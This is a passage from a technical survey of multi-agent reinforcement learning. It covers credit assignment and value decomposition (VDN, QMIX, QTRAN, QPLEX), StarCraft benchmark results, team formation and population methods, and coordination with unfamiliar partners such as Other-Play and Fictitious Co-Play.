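Calculating Shapley values exactly soon takes too much computation, since each of twelve robots could join 2,048 different groups. Wang, Zhang and colleagues train a network to estimate how much each agent adds when it joins a group, with groups formed in random order, and use these estimates as the agent's critic. Their algorithm, SQDDPG, learned faster than MADDPG and COMA in tasks involving covering landmarks, predators and prey, and a traffic junction. However, the whole team acts in every training episode, so the network has to estimate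 how smaller groups would do without data from them. *Shapley Value Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds SHAQ, a version of Q-learning for discrete actions that should ideally arrive at the same values.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect Shapley credit to lead to the best team result, but their argument applies only if two separate groups never do worse by merging. The pickers violate this condition because v(A, B) is 4, which is less than v(A) + v(B) = 8. Redundant members are common in real teams, so the argument often won't apply.

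### Whom to drop

Suppose the night manager wants to reduce the fleet, and running each robot costs the value of 2 orders an hour. The obvious rule is to drop every robot whose credit is below 2.

With difference rewards, this rule drops both A and B. C completes nothing alone, so the net result is −2. The zeros are correct, since removing either A or B alone doesn't lower the team's reward, but they can't be added to predict the effect of removing both.

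With Shapley values, the rule keeps all three robots because their credits of 3, 3 and 4 all exceed 2, and the net result is 10 − 6 = 4. The best choice is C with either picker, which yields 10 − 4 = 6, but the rule doesn't select that team with either set of credits.

Recalculating difference rewards after each departure solves the problem here. Once A has left, B's difference reward is v(B, C) − v(C) = 10, so B would be kept. Credit that helps a fixed team learn may not be a good guide to who should be on it, so it is safer to test the smaller team before adopting it.

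### Value decomposition

Value decomposition doesn't calculate credit from a formula. Each agent has its own network Qᵢ, which takes only that agent's history as input, and the training algorithm adjusts all the networks so that together they predict the team's return. In the value-decomposition network, or VDN, of Sunehag and colleagues, the prediction is a plain sum:

Q(h, a) ≈ Σ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ)

Training minimises the squared difference between the sum of the agents' Q-values and r + γ Σ max Qᵢ(h′ᵢ, a′ᵢ), where r is the shared reward. No agent receives an individual reward. If the team's return is high whenever robot 3 takes a certain action, and doesn't depend on what robot 7 does, the best fit attributes the difference to robot 3.

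After training, each agent picks the action with the highest Qᵢ. Raising any term raises the sum, so these separate choices also maximise the predicted team value. The number of values to compare therefore grows only in proportion to team size. Amato cautions that Qᵢ is not an estimate of any particular return, because training constrains only the total.

In the picker example, if all three robots decide at random whether to work, the best additive fit gives A and B a credit of 3.5 each for working rather than idling, and C a credit of 4.5. These credits are all positive, so all three robots choose to work. But the same fit predicts 11 orders for the full team and 4 for C alone, while the true figures are 10 and 0. The credits also depend on the data. Once the robots nearly always work, the fit mostly reflects what happens when one of them stops, and A's credit falls towards its difference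 reward of zero.

Sunehag and colleagues tested VDN on seven two-agent tasks in small mazes, where each agent saw only a few squares ahead. Value decomposition did much better than independent learners and central controllers. In Fetch, the team earns 3 points when an agent collects an item and 5 when an agent returns one. Although the points were shared, the agents' separate values came to match their own deliveries, with one agent's value rising just before it dropped off an item. The lazy agent still appeared on the Fetch map with a single corridor, unless the two agents shared network weights.

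QMIX replaces the sum with a more flexible function. *QMIX* (2018) introduced the method, and Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the longer account. A mixing network combines the agents' values, subject to one condition:

∂Q/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent i

A higher value for one agent must never lower the predicted value for the team. This is enough to ensure that the agents' separate best choices, judged by their own values, also form the joint choice with the highest predicted value. The network meets this condition because all its weights are non-negative. Other networks generate these weights from the simulator's full state, so the way the values combine can change with the situation. After training, the agents don't need these networks or the full state.

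QMIX can represent the number of orders the three robots complete exactly, because adding a robot never reduces that number. It can learn that C adds 6 orders alongside a picker but none alone, which a sum of individual values can't express.

### A game that VDN and QMIX get wrong

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, constructed a game in which this condition fails. Two agents each pick A, B or C once, and share the payoff:

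| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent 1: B | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 1: C | −12 | 0 | 0 |

The best result requires both agents to pick A. But with a partner who picks at random, A averages (8 − 12 − 12)/3 = −5.33, while B and C each average −4. An agent that judges its actions by these averages learns to avoid A, as in the Climb Game. COMA's central critic doesn't prevent this, because better credit assignment doesn't help when a good action actually does turn out badly with an untrained partner.

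VDN builds its sum from the same averages. The best additive fit gives the pair (A, A) a value of −6.2 and each of the four safe pairs a value of −3.6.

QMIX fails for a different reason. It can represent a game only if each agent's ranking of its actions stays the same whatever the others do at that moment. In this game, agent 1 does better with A if agent 2 picks A, and better with B if agent 2 picks B. The mixing network therefore needs Q₁(A) > Q₁(B) in the first case and Q₁(B) > Q₁(A) in the second. Q₁ can't meet both requirements because it doesn't depend on agent 2's choice.

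Son and colleagues trained the methods on 20,000 steps of random play, which covers every pair of actions many times. VDN's agents settled on C and B, for a payoff of 0. QMIX estimated the value of every pair containing A at −8.08 and the others at about 0. These estimates are close to the best fit that ranks A last, because the five payoffs involving A average (8 − 48)/5 = −8. Ranking A first would fit the table slightly better, with a total squared error of 288 instead of 320. Training probably didn't find that solution because the average payoffs early in training rank A last.

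### QTRAN and QPLEX

Both methods start from the minimum requirement for decentralised execution, which is that the team's best joint action must consist of each agent's own best action. Son and colleagues called this the Individual-Global-Max (IGM) principle. The agents' values don't have to match the team's in any other way.

QTRAN learns an unrestricted joint value Q next to the individual values, and links them through a condition:

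Σ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) − Q(h, a) + V(h) = 0 if every agent picks its own best action, and ≥ 0 otherwise

The term V(h) corrects for what individual agents can't observe, and is zero in the matrix game. The sum of the agents' values must therefore be right for the chosen pair of actions, but may be far too high for other pairs. QTRAN's agents valued action A at 3.84 and 4.16, which sum to 8.00, the true payoff. When agent 1 picks A and agent 2 picks B, the sum was 6.13 but the true payoff is −12. This error is harmless because 6.13 is still below 8 and both agents choose A.

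In a harder test, predators earned 1 point if at least two caught a prey together, and lost points if one caught it alone. With four predators and the larger penalties, the VDN and QMIX predators learned to run away from the prey. A variant of QTRAN with a stricter condition learned to hunt even at the largest penalty, but basic QTRAN never reached a positive score there.

QTRAN enforces its condition only through penalties in the training loss, so the networks may violate it. QPLEX builds IGM into the network itself. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *QPLEX*, split each agent's value into its maximum Vᵢ and an advantage Aᵢ = Qᵢ − Vᵢ, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. They then combine them as

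Q(h, a) = Σ Vᵢ + Σ λᵢ(h, a) Aᵢ, with every λᵢ > 0

(The full version also rescales each agent's values using central information.) Because the weights are positive, any departure from an agent's best action lowers the total, but the size of the drop can depend on the whole joint action. In the matrix game, the Vᵢ can add up to 8, with B and C each having an advantage of −1 for both agents. If one agent departs from A, a weight of 20 gives 8 − 20 = −12. If both depart, weights of 4 each give 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. The formula reproduces all nine payoffs.

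Wang, Ren and colleagues prove that QPLEX can represent every set of values that satisfies IGM. Son and colleagues made a similar claim for QTRAN, but Amato notes that their proof shows only that QTRAN's solutions satisfy IGM, not that QTRAN can reach every solution that does. He adds that common implementations of QPLEX compute the weights from the simulator's state instead of the agents' histories, so they are not fully general when agents observe only part of the state.

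The matrix experiments used random play throughout, so they tested whether a method can represent the answer once it has the data. In ordinary training, agents explore less as they learn, and two agents that have begun to avoid action A will rarely choose it at the same time.

### The StarCraft record

The main evidence for these methods comes from StarCraft battles. Foerster and colleagues ran an early version in 2017, with 35 training runs per method. The numbers are percentages of battles won:

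| Battle | Hand-written rule | Better of two local critics | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 39 | 47 |

The last two columns isolate the effect of the counterfactual baseline, which added 4 to 10 points. In the mixed battle, a simple rule of running forward and attacking one enemy at a time still beat every learned policy on average.

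Rashid and colleagues then introduced the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a standard set of battles in StarCraft II. On it, QMIX learned faster and won more than COMA, VDN and independent Q-learning, especially on the harder maps and with mixed unit types. QMIX needed both the state information and the nonlinear mixing to do well consistently. QTRAN did poorly, which Rashid and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of minimising its penalties.

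Wang, Ren and colleagues confirmed this on 17 maps, 14 of them from SMAC. QTRAN came last, although it had solved the matrix games. QPLEX had the highest average win rate, by at least 10 percentage points. It was the clear winner on up to eight maps and behind on two. Later in training it was the clear winner on only five, partly because other methods also approached a 100 per cent win rate on the easy maps.

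Near-perfect scores were one sign that SMAC had become too easy, but it also had a more serious problem. Its battles start from almost the same position each time, and the 2022 paper introducing its successor, SMACv2, showed that agents could win on many maps with no information except the time step and their own identity. Such agents replay a memorised sequence of actions without reacting to anything, so a high win rate on SMAC is weak evidence that a method can coordinate agents based on what they observe. SMACv2 randomises the unit types and starting positions so that memorised sequences no longer suffice.

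As of September 2026, Amato ranks QPLEX among the best methods that combine central training with decentralised execution. He writes that more sophisticated methods often beat VDN, a common baseline, and that newer methods often beat QTRAN. Weighted QMIX, which gives more weight to promising joint actions during training, can beat QMIX but is less widely used than QPLEX or MAPPO. The extended benchmark of 2025 casts doubt on whether this ranking holds for every kind of task. For a team with discrete actions and a shared reward, QMIX and QPLEX are worth testing alongside MAPPO and IPPO.

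## Choosing who is on the team and who does what

QMIX, MAPPO and similar methods train a team that somebody else has picked. The night manager needs a method that also learns whom to pick and what job to give each member. Researchers have built several such methods for games and simulated robots.

### Negotiating for a place

Sometimes there is no manager, and the agents must agree among themselves on who works together and how to divide the reward. *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* studies this with five self-interested agents. Each agent has a randomly drawn weight of around 6, and any group with a total weight of at least 15 can do the job. The first such group to reach an agreement gets the whole reward.

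In one version, a randomly chosen agent proposes a team and a division of the reward. If every proposed member accepts, the game ends. If anyone refuses, there is a fixed probability that the game ends and nobody earns anything. Otherwise, a new round begins with another proposer. In a spatial version, agents move to coloured patches on a grid and state the share of the reward they demand. A team forms once the agents on one patch have enough combined weight and their demands add up to no more than the reward. All the agents know the weights.

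The agents trained for 500,000 games on 150 sets of weights, and the researchers tested them on 50 new sets. In a group with four learners, a hand-written bot that expected a share in proportion to its weight earned 17.8 per cent of the reward, and a bot that used Shapley values earned 18.5 per cent. A learner in the same position earned 20.3 per cent, though that figure must be slightly high because five agents can't average more than 20 per cent. Both bots were simple, and the four learners had trained alongside the one they faced. Against learners that had trained with the weight-based bot, the Shapley bot's share rose only to 18.8 per cent.

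The learners' shares were mostly close to their Shapley values. When some agents had much more bargaining power than others, the shares were more equal than the Shapley values, even if the agents could observe those values. An agent's bargaining power can differ from its weight. For example, if two parties in a parliament have 49 seats each, a third has 2, and 50 are needed to govern, any two parties can govern together, so the smallest has as much bargaining power as the others. On the grid, the heaviest agent's share fell when it started far from the patches, because the others had time to agree without it.

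### Matching leaders with followers

When robots share a single owner, they don't need to negotiate how to divide rewards, but some may still work better together than others. *Learning Bilateral Team Formation in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Moslemi and Lee, 2025) divides a StarCraft army into groups, each with one leader and its followers. An attention network learns to score how relevant each agent is to every other, and a matching algorithm forms the groups by treating these scores as the agents' preferences. A QMIX-style mixing network then combines the agents' values, taking the groups into account, and an extra training term makes the internal states of agents in the same group more alike.

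Moslemi and Lee compared two ways of matching leaders with followers. In deferred acceptance, a leader with a free place invites the follower it prefers among those it hasn't yet asked. Each follower holds one invitation and drops it if a better one arrives. The resulting groups are stable, meaning that no leader and follower would both prefer each other to their current arrangement. The other method assigns followers one at a time, each to the available leader that gives the highest combined score. An early follower can take a place that would have suited a later one better.

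The published tables cover 21 test combinations of scenario, team size and number of leaders, and stable matching won more battles in 20 of them. (The figure in the paper's text is 26 out of 27.) Moslemi and Lee suspect that stable groups change less often, so the agents switch policies less. The method only assigns followers to leaders, since it fixes the leaders beforehand and keeps the groups about equal in size. It also needs a central matcher during the battle, so execution is not fully decentralised.

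Preferences are harder to learn if agents discover a partner's quality only by working together. *Learn to Match* (2026) provides a benchmark for this problem, modelled on hiring. Workers and firms first interview each other, which gives them noisy information but no reward. They may then form a pair, and either side can end the arrangement later. Only pairs that stay together earn anything, so further interviews take up time that could have earned rewards.

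### Picking a team from a changing pool

*Transformer Guided Coevolution* (Rajbhandari, Dasgupta and Sofge, 2025) presents BERTeam, a method that treats a team like a sentence in which each word is an agent. A transformer, the kind of network used in language models, receives a team with some members hidden and outputs, for each gap, a probability for every agent in the pool. To build a team, BERTeam starts with every place hidden and fills them one at a time, so each choice takes the earlier ones into account.

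BERTeam trains on teams that won their games. It also picks the teams that play, so it could keep picking the same ones it picked early on. Rajbhandari and colleagues counter this by giving more weight to wins by teams that BERTeam rarely picks. Meanwhile, the agents learn by PPO, and after each round the algorithm replaces a few weak agents with copies of strong ones. It replaces only a few at a time because what the transformer has learned about an agent is useless once that agent is gone.

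The tests used a simulated two-against-two game of capture the flag between robot boats. With seven hand-written policies to choose from, BERTeam at first favoured two fast attackers. After about 500 rounds of training, it favoured a fast attacker and a fast defender, which was also the best pair in an exhaustive tournament.

The pool of 50 learning agents, 36 defensive and 14 aggressive, allowed 1,275 possible pairs. About 75 per cent of BERTeam's picks combined one agent of each type. However, the strongest pair, which BERTeam also picked most often, consisted of two aggressive agents.

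On a chess-style rating scale, BERTeam's teams averaged 919. Teams from MCAA, an earlier selection method, averaged 817 when the agents learned in the same way. The gap corresponds to BERTeam's teams winning about 64 per cent of games against MCAA's. The comparison may put MCAA at a disadvantage, because it learns only how many members to take from each of several subpopulations and was designed for robots of physically different kinds. BERTeam's teams were still weaker than the hand-written teams, which averaged 1,000. A pair's strength explained only about a quarter of the variation in how often BERTeam picked it.

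### Building a population

The pool of available agents limits how good a team a selector can choose. Population methods build this pool by repeatedly training agents, evaluating them against each other, selecting among them, and adding new ones.

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents at once to play capture the flag in a 3D video game on randomly generated maps. For each match, the system drew teammates and opponents of similar skill from the population, so that the outcome was uncertain enough to learn from. A win or loss after five minutes gives little information about which of thousands of actions helped, so each agent used reinforcement learning to maximise its own internal rewards, which assigned values to events such as capturing a flag.

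Population-based training ran on top of this. It replaced agents that did badly with copies of better ones, mutating the copies' internal rewards and settings such as the learning rate. Internal rewards that led to wins survived, while those that only taught agents to collect points tended to disappear.

On maps that were new to both sides, a pair of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than a pair of human players. Two professional games testers practised for twelve hours against one fixed pair of agents and still won only 25 per cent of games. Some of the agents' advantage came from faster reactions and better aim. They reacted to a new opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, and 80 per cent of their shots hit, compared with 48 per cent. When Jaderberg and colleagues lowered the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents won less often, but still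 more often than the humans.

Population-based training keeps only the current agents, so a strategy that none of them uses any more drops out of practice. Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, avoids this by keeping every policy. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the following loop:

1. Start with one random policy for each player.
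2. Play every combination of stored policies and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Use the table to calculate how often each player should use each stored policy, for example in a Nash equilibrium.
4. For each player, train a new policy against others drawn at these frequencies. Add it to the store and return to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, if the store contains only rock, the next policy to learn is paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of the game with just those two is always to play paper, and the next policy to learn is scissors. With all three in the store, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no new policy can improve on it. Any single-agent learning method will work in step 4 because the other players' policies stay fixed during that step. With perfect responses, the loop reaches an equilibrium in any finite two-player game, though it may have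 to store every strategy first.

The table grows quickly as players are added. With ten policies each, two players need 100 entries and four need 10,000. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies these simulated games as the part of the method that takes the most computation.

*Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2023) extends the loop to games between two teams. Each team counts as one player, and step 4 uses MAPPO to train a line-up of one policy per member. The members may agree on a line-up before the game but can't communicate during it. If the trained line-ups are close enough to the best possible responses, the method converges to an equilibrium between the two teams.

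A second version also combines members from different stored line-ups. Ten stored pairs give 100 possible pairs without further training, although the payoff table has more entries to fill. Both versions beat ordinary self-play in a football simulator, and the second did better than the first. The convergence guarantee is of limited use in a game of that size, because computing the best joint response is intractable in general. *Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (2024) makes that step easier by updating teammates one after another, and in theory each update is guaranteed to improve the team's reward.

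### When specialists are worth having

The robots in a team can share one policy network or have one each. With a shared network, every robot's experience improves the same policy, so learning takes less data, but two robots with the same observations behave alike. Separate networks let the robots specialise, but each robot learns only from its own experience. Compromises include adding a robot's identity number to the input of a shared network, or sharing only some of the layers.

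Specialisation doesn't always help. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, work out when it can. In their model, each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. An inner function T turns the agents' efforts on a task into a score for that task, and an outer function U combines the scores into the team's reward. The heterogeneity gain is

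ΔR = R_het − R_hom

where R_het is the best possible reward if each agent may divide its effort differently, and R_hom is the best if they must all divide it the same way.

Suppose four robots serve four aisles. An aisle can use at most one full-time robot, so the aisle's score is the largest effort any robot puts into it (T = max). Every order needs goods from all four aisles, so the worst-served aisle determines the reward (U = min). With one robot per aisle, the reward is 1. Identical robots do best by spending a quarter of their time in each aisle, for a reward of 1/4, so the gain from specializing is 3/4. The table lists the gain for other combinations. The second number in each cell applies if robots can't split their time.

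| | T = min | T = mean | T = max |
|---|---|---|---|
| **U = min** | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.25 | 0.75 / 1 |
| **U = mean** | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| **U = max** | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

More generally, the gain depends on whether T increases when the same total effort is spread less evenly among the agents. If it does, reassigning four identical robots so that each works full time in one aisle raises every score, because the total effort in each aisle stays the same but now comes from one robot. Specialists therefore do better than identical robots, unless the best plan for identical robots is to put them all on one task. If T instead increases when effort is spread more evenly, replacing the robots' different schedules with their average never lowers a score, so specialists offer no gain. This second result assumes that robots can split their time.

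In a one-step version of the problem, the gains of trained agents matched these numbers. In a longer navigation task, the gain was positive only with T = max and U = min or mean, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicted results well in tag and football.

Agents don't always need separate networks to specialise. When agents with a shared network could observe each other, the advantage of separate networks disappeared. A robot that sees another robot heading for aisle 1 can go to aisle 2 under the same policy. Comparing agents' behaviour is therefore a better way to measure diversity than comparing their network weights. System neural diversity, developed by Bettini and other researchers, measures how much two agents' action probabilities differ when they receive the same observations, averaged over all pairs of agents. A high value doesn't mean that the task rewards different behaviour.

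### Learned roles

Agents can share whatever their roles have in common, rather than all using one network or each having their own. *ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020) represents a role as a list of numbers drawn from a learned distribution, and each agent's policy depends on its current role. Agents with similar roles share much of their learning, while those with different roles can specialise. Two extra training terms encourage roles that can be recognised from an agent's behaviour and that lead to different behaviour. No one defines the roles in advance, and they can change during a battle.

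ROMA improved on the best earlier results on the SMAC benchmark, but agents can win many of its maps with memorised moves, so this is weak evidence that the roles respond to what is happening. RODE, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, first groups actions that have similar effects and assigns one group to each role. An agent picks a role every few steps and chooses only from that role's actions until the next pick, which leaves it fewer actions to consider at each step.

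Agents can also develop roles without any special mechanism. In *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) divided agents in social dilemmas into teams. The agents learned distinct roles within their teams and earned more reward than when all the agents had the same interests. This may be because a reward shared by fewer agents is easier to learn from.

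### Teams that change size

A team's size may change during a task if a robot breaks down or others join. Attention networks can handle this because they accept any number of agents. COPA, a 2021 method, adds a coach that observes everything and periodically broadcasts strategies to however many agents there are. As Moslemi and Lee point out, the coach means that execution is no longer strictly decentralised, and COPA relies on predefined teams in training.

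Moslemi and Lee trained their own method on teams of three to five units and tested it on larger ones. These are the percentages of battles won in a scenario with two unit types:

| Method | 3–5 units (training) | 6 units | 7 units | 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable matching | 62.4 | 53.1 | 44.2 | 36.4 |
| REFIL (attention without matching) | 67.4 | 44.1 | 35.2 | 23.6 |
| MAPPO | 25.6 | 12.9 | 14.8 | 3.6 |

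Stable matching's win rate fell the least, but still by more than a third. Some of the decline may be because larger battles are harder. The figures also slightly favor the method, because they use the best number of leaders for each test size, and the results for REFIL and MAPPO come from another group's experiments. In a scenario with marines, marauders and medical units, other methods did better at all three test sizes.

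A team's mix of skills can change even if its size doesn't. *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) tests how well agents handle such changes in StarCraft teams of ten. In the harder version, agents train only in teams that combine two unit types, but some test teams consist of ten units of a single type, so the agents can't rely on a second type as they could in training.

For very large teams, mean-field methods let each agent respond to how the whole population is distributed instead of to individuals, so the policy's input doesn't grow with the team. *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (2025) takes policies trained with 100 agents a side and deploys them with 1,000 and 1,500 a side. However, in *Population-aware Online Mirror Descent for Mean-Field Games with Common Noise* (2025), a team of 500 agents that had learned to spread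 out evenly still did so after 200 more joined partway through, but not after a much larger group joined.

A similar simplification can work for small teams. *Post-Training Policy Replication for Strategy-Following Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning across Team Sizes* (2026) replaces separate information about each teammate with a combined map that has the same format for any number of agents. Four agents learned to collect objects about as well with this map as with the separate information.

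### Too many teams to test

If an agent can appear more than once in a team, a pool of 50 agents gives 1,275 possible teams of two and about 3.2 million teams of five. Comparing two pools by playing every pair from one against every pair from the other would take about 1.6 million match-ups, so Rajbhandari and colleagues sampled 10,000 games for each comparison. BERTeam generates a team quickly by filling the places one at a time, but for teams that have never played, it has to rely on similarities between agents. Its designers tested it only on teams of two.

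*Correlated Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Subteams* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, the growing number of joint actions, and reduces it by dividing agents into subteams. Agents coordinate closely within their subteam and only to a limited extent with the rest. This helps if most of the important interactions are within subteams.

Rating each agent separately and picking the highest-rated ones is much simpler than assessing whole teams, but it can produce a poor team. The two pickers who share an aisle, for example, perform best alone but work poorly together. An agent's results can also depend on the particular partners it trained with. Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents several times from different random starting points, then swapped players between pairs. In laser tag, where the two players score by tagging each other, their combined reward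 fell by 34 per cent on a small map and 72 per cent on the largest. The players had all trained in the same way, so a selector could not have predicted the drop from their training records.

The loss was only 2 per cent in a task where both agents had to reach their destinations, and less than 1 per cent when they gathered apples. Separate ratings may therefore be good enough where agents hardly need to adapt to each other. In laser tag, a parallel version of PSRO reduced the losses to between 5 and 15 per cent by training each policy against a mixture of others. But on two of the three maps, the players trained this way scored slightly less with their original partners than independent learners did.

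BERTeam rates an agent by making it the captain, picking the other members to suit it, and crediting the team's result to the captain alone. The rating therefore measures how good a team BERTeam can build around that agent from the current pool. If a key partner leaves the pool, the rating is out of date even though the captain's policy hasn't changed.

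## Working with partners not met in training

Agents that play well with their training partners can do much worse with others, as the laser-tag players did when they swapped partners. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a much smaller game to explain such failures. Two players face ten identical levers, and each pulls one without seeing the other's choice. Both receive 1 point if they chose the same lever and nothing otherwise.

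When two agents train together, they soon happen to pull one lever, say lever 3, slightly more often than the others. Each agent then does best to pull that lever more often, and eventually neither has a reason to try another. A pair trained separately may settle just as firmly on lever 8. Each pair scores 1 in every game, but if two separately trained pairs exchange members, the new partners match only if both pairs settled on the same lever, which has a probability of one in ten.

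More training can't help, because both pairs already have perfect scores. This is less of a problem in competitive games. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent playing against a copy of itself earns reward by exploiting the copy's weaknesses, so it keeps meeting new situations. In a cooperative game, exploration stops once the players agree. Researchers call an agent's score with its training partners its self-play score, and its score with agents from separate training runs its cross-play score.

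### Ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination

Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, set the challenge of building a single agent that can work with previously unknown teammates. They compare this to a pick-up football game, in which a good newcomer goes in goal if nobody else has. To compare two candidates, they draw a task and a competent team, remove one member at random, and let each candidate take that member's place in turn. After many draws, the candidate with the higher total score is the better ad hoc teammate.

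When an agent joins a team of unfamiliar partners, its designer can't change the other members, who may not even know that they are on a team. The agent can learn about them during play, and sometimes it helps to teach them. Suppose the agent knows which of three slot machines pays best, while its partner can use only the other two and doesn't know which of them is better. The agent may then do well to play one of those two once, so that the partner sees the result.

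In zero-shot coordination, as Hu and colleagues define it, several designers, such as carmakers whose vehicles will meet on the road, build agents that must work together. The designers may agree in advance on a learning rule, but not on the policies it produces. Their agents train separately and then play together. The partners are less arbitrary than in ad hoc teamwork, because they all come from a rule meant for working with unfamiliar partners, but the agents have no time to learn about each other or adjust during play.

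Later researchers often ignore the difference. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) treat the two terms as synonyms in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, although the people in their experiments had not agreed on a learning rule with anyone.

### Other-Play

Suppose one of the ten levers now pays only 0.9. Self-play still settles on one of the nine better levers, so two agents trained separately match one time in nine and earn 0.11 points on average. But the 0.9 lever is the only one that both can identify without prior agreement. If both choose it for that reason, they earn 0.9.

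Other-Play turns this reasoning into a training objective:

maximise E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

J is the expected return and φ is a random relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, φ shuffles the nine equal levers and leaves the 0.9 lever alone. An agent that always pulls lever 3 then matches its relabelled partner only one time in nine, so training favours the 0.9 lever. The algorithm gives each agent its own relabelling in every episode and otherwise trains as usual.

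Hu and colleagues tested the method in Hanabi. Players must lay down cards in each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, scoring at most 25 points, and three mistakes end the game. Players can't see their own cards, so they depend on a limited supply of hints about colour or number. Because the colours are interchangeable, *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) counts 120 possible relabellings.

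For each method, Hu and colleagues trained twelve two-player agents, using three random starting points for each of four network designs, and tested every pairing. The base algorithm was SAD, the best learning method for Hanabi at the time.

| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
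| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

One SAD agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play removes codes that depend on a particular colour, with almost no loss in self-play performance. The card-prediction task, in which the agent only predicts whether a card is playable, improved play with new partners slightly more when each method was used alone. It probably discourages secret codes by making agents rely on what they know about the cards.

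Twenty members of a board-game club played one game of Hanabi with each of two agents. With the best Other-Play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games. With a self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85 per cent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so a good cross-play score with such similar agents is weak evidence about play with people. Twenty players is also a small sample. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) instead provides artificial Hanabi partners modelled on a large set of human games, but says that these still need checking against direct play with people.

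Other-Play works only if the designer knows the game's symmetries, and even then it may allow more than one optimal policy. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives an example with two levers and two rounds, in which the players see each other's first choice. If they match in round one, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Relabelling the levers never turns "repeat" into "switch", so either rule is optimal under Other-Play. If one agent repeats and the other switches, they will always fail in round two after matching in round one.

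K-level reasoning, which needs no list of symmetries, trains one agent to play with a random partner, the next to play with that agent, and so on. Hu and colleagues had tried this in Hanabi without success, but *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports competitive cross-play scores from training all levels at the same time.

### Fictitious Co-Play

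Much of the later research uses Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and deliver the soup for a shared reward. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced the game as a benchmark. Agents trained by self-play did very well with each other, but much worse with a network trained to imitate human players.

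Strouse and colleagues' Fictitious Co-Play first trains 32 agents separately in self-play, each from a different random starting point. It saves a copy of each agent at the start of training, when it reaches half its final reward, and at the end, which gives 96 partners. A new agent then trains with partners drawn at random from this pool. Agents from separate runs can follow different conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise around a counter, and the early copies are less skilled.

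A new agent has to adapt to its partners when they no longer learn. In population-based training, members that share a reward tend to converge on one style. MADDPG's policy ensembles give the agent varied partners, but those partners train alongside it.

Without the early copies, average deliveries fell from 10.6 to 4.7 when the partner was a model of human play, and from 8.6 to 1.0 when the partner was untrained. In a study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games. They delivered more soup with Fictitious Co-Play agents than with any of the three alternatives, one of which had trained with a model of human play, and they preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agents as partners. Like the human players, these agents used both cooking pots about equally, while the other agents used one much more than the other.

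A pool of partners that all maximise the same reward may still leave out what people want to do. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), onion soup takes fewer moves than tomato soup, so every agent in the pool learns to cook onions. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils it.

*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) searches directly for varied conventions, each of which works well in self-play but badly with the others. In its study, people followed several different conventions in Overcooked. An ordinary self-play policy behaved well in only half of the situations where the conventions differ.

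### Inferring the partner's type

An agent can also try to work out during the game what kind of partner it has. In the usual approach, it has a list of possible types and updates their probabilities after every move:

P(type | moves) ∝ P(type) × P(moves | type)

Suppose two robots meet head-on in an aisle, and robot 1 assigns equal probability to robot 2 being a "keeps left" or a "keeps right" type. If the first type steps left 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, one step to the left by robot 2 raises the probability of "keeps left" to 80 per cent, and a second raises it to 94 per cent. Robot 1 then uses the response it has prepared for that type.

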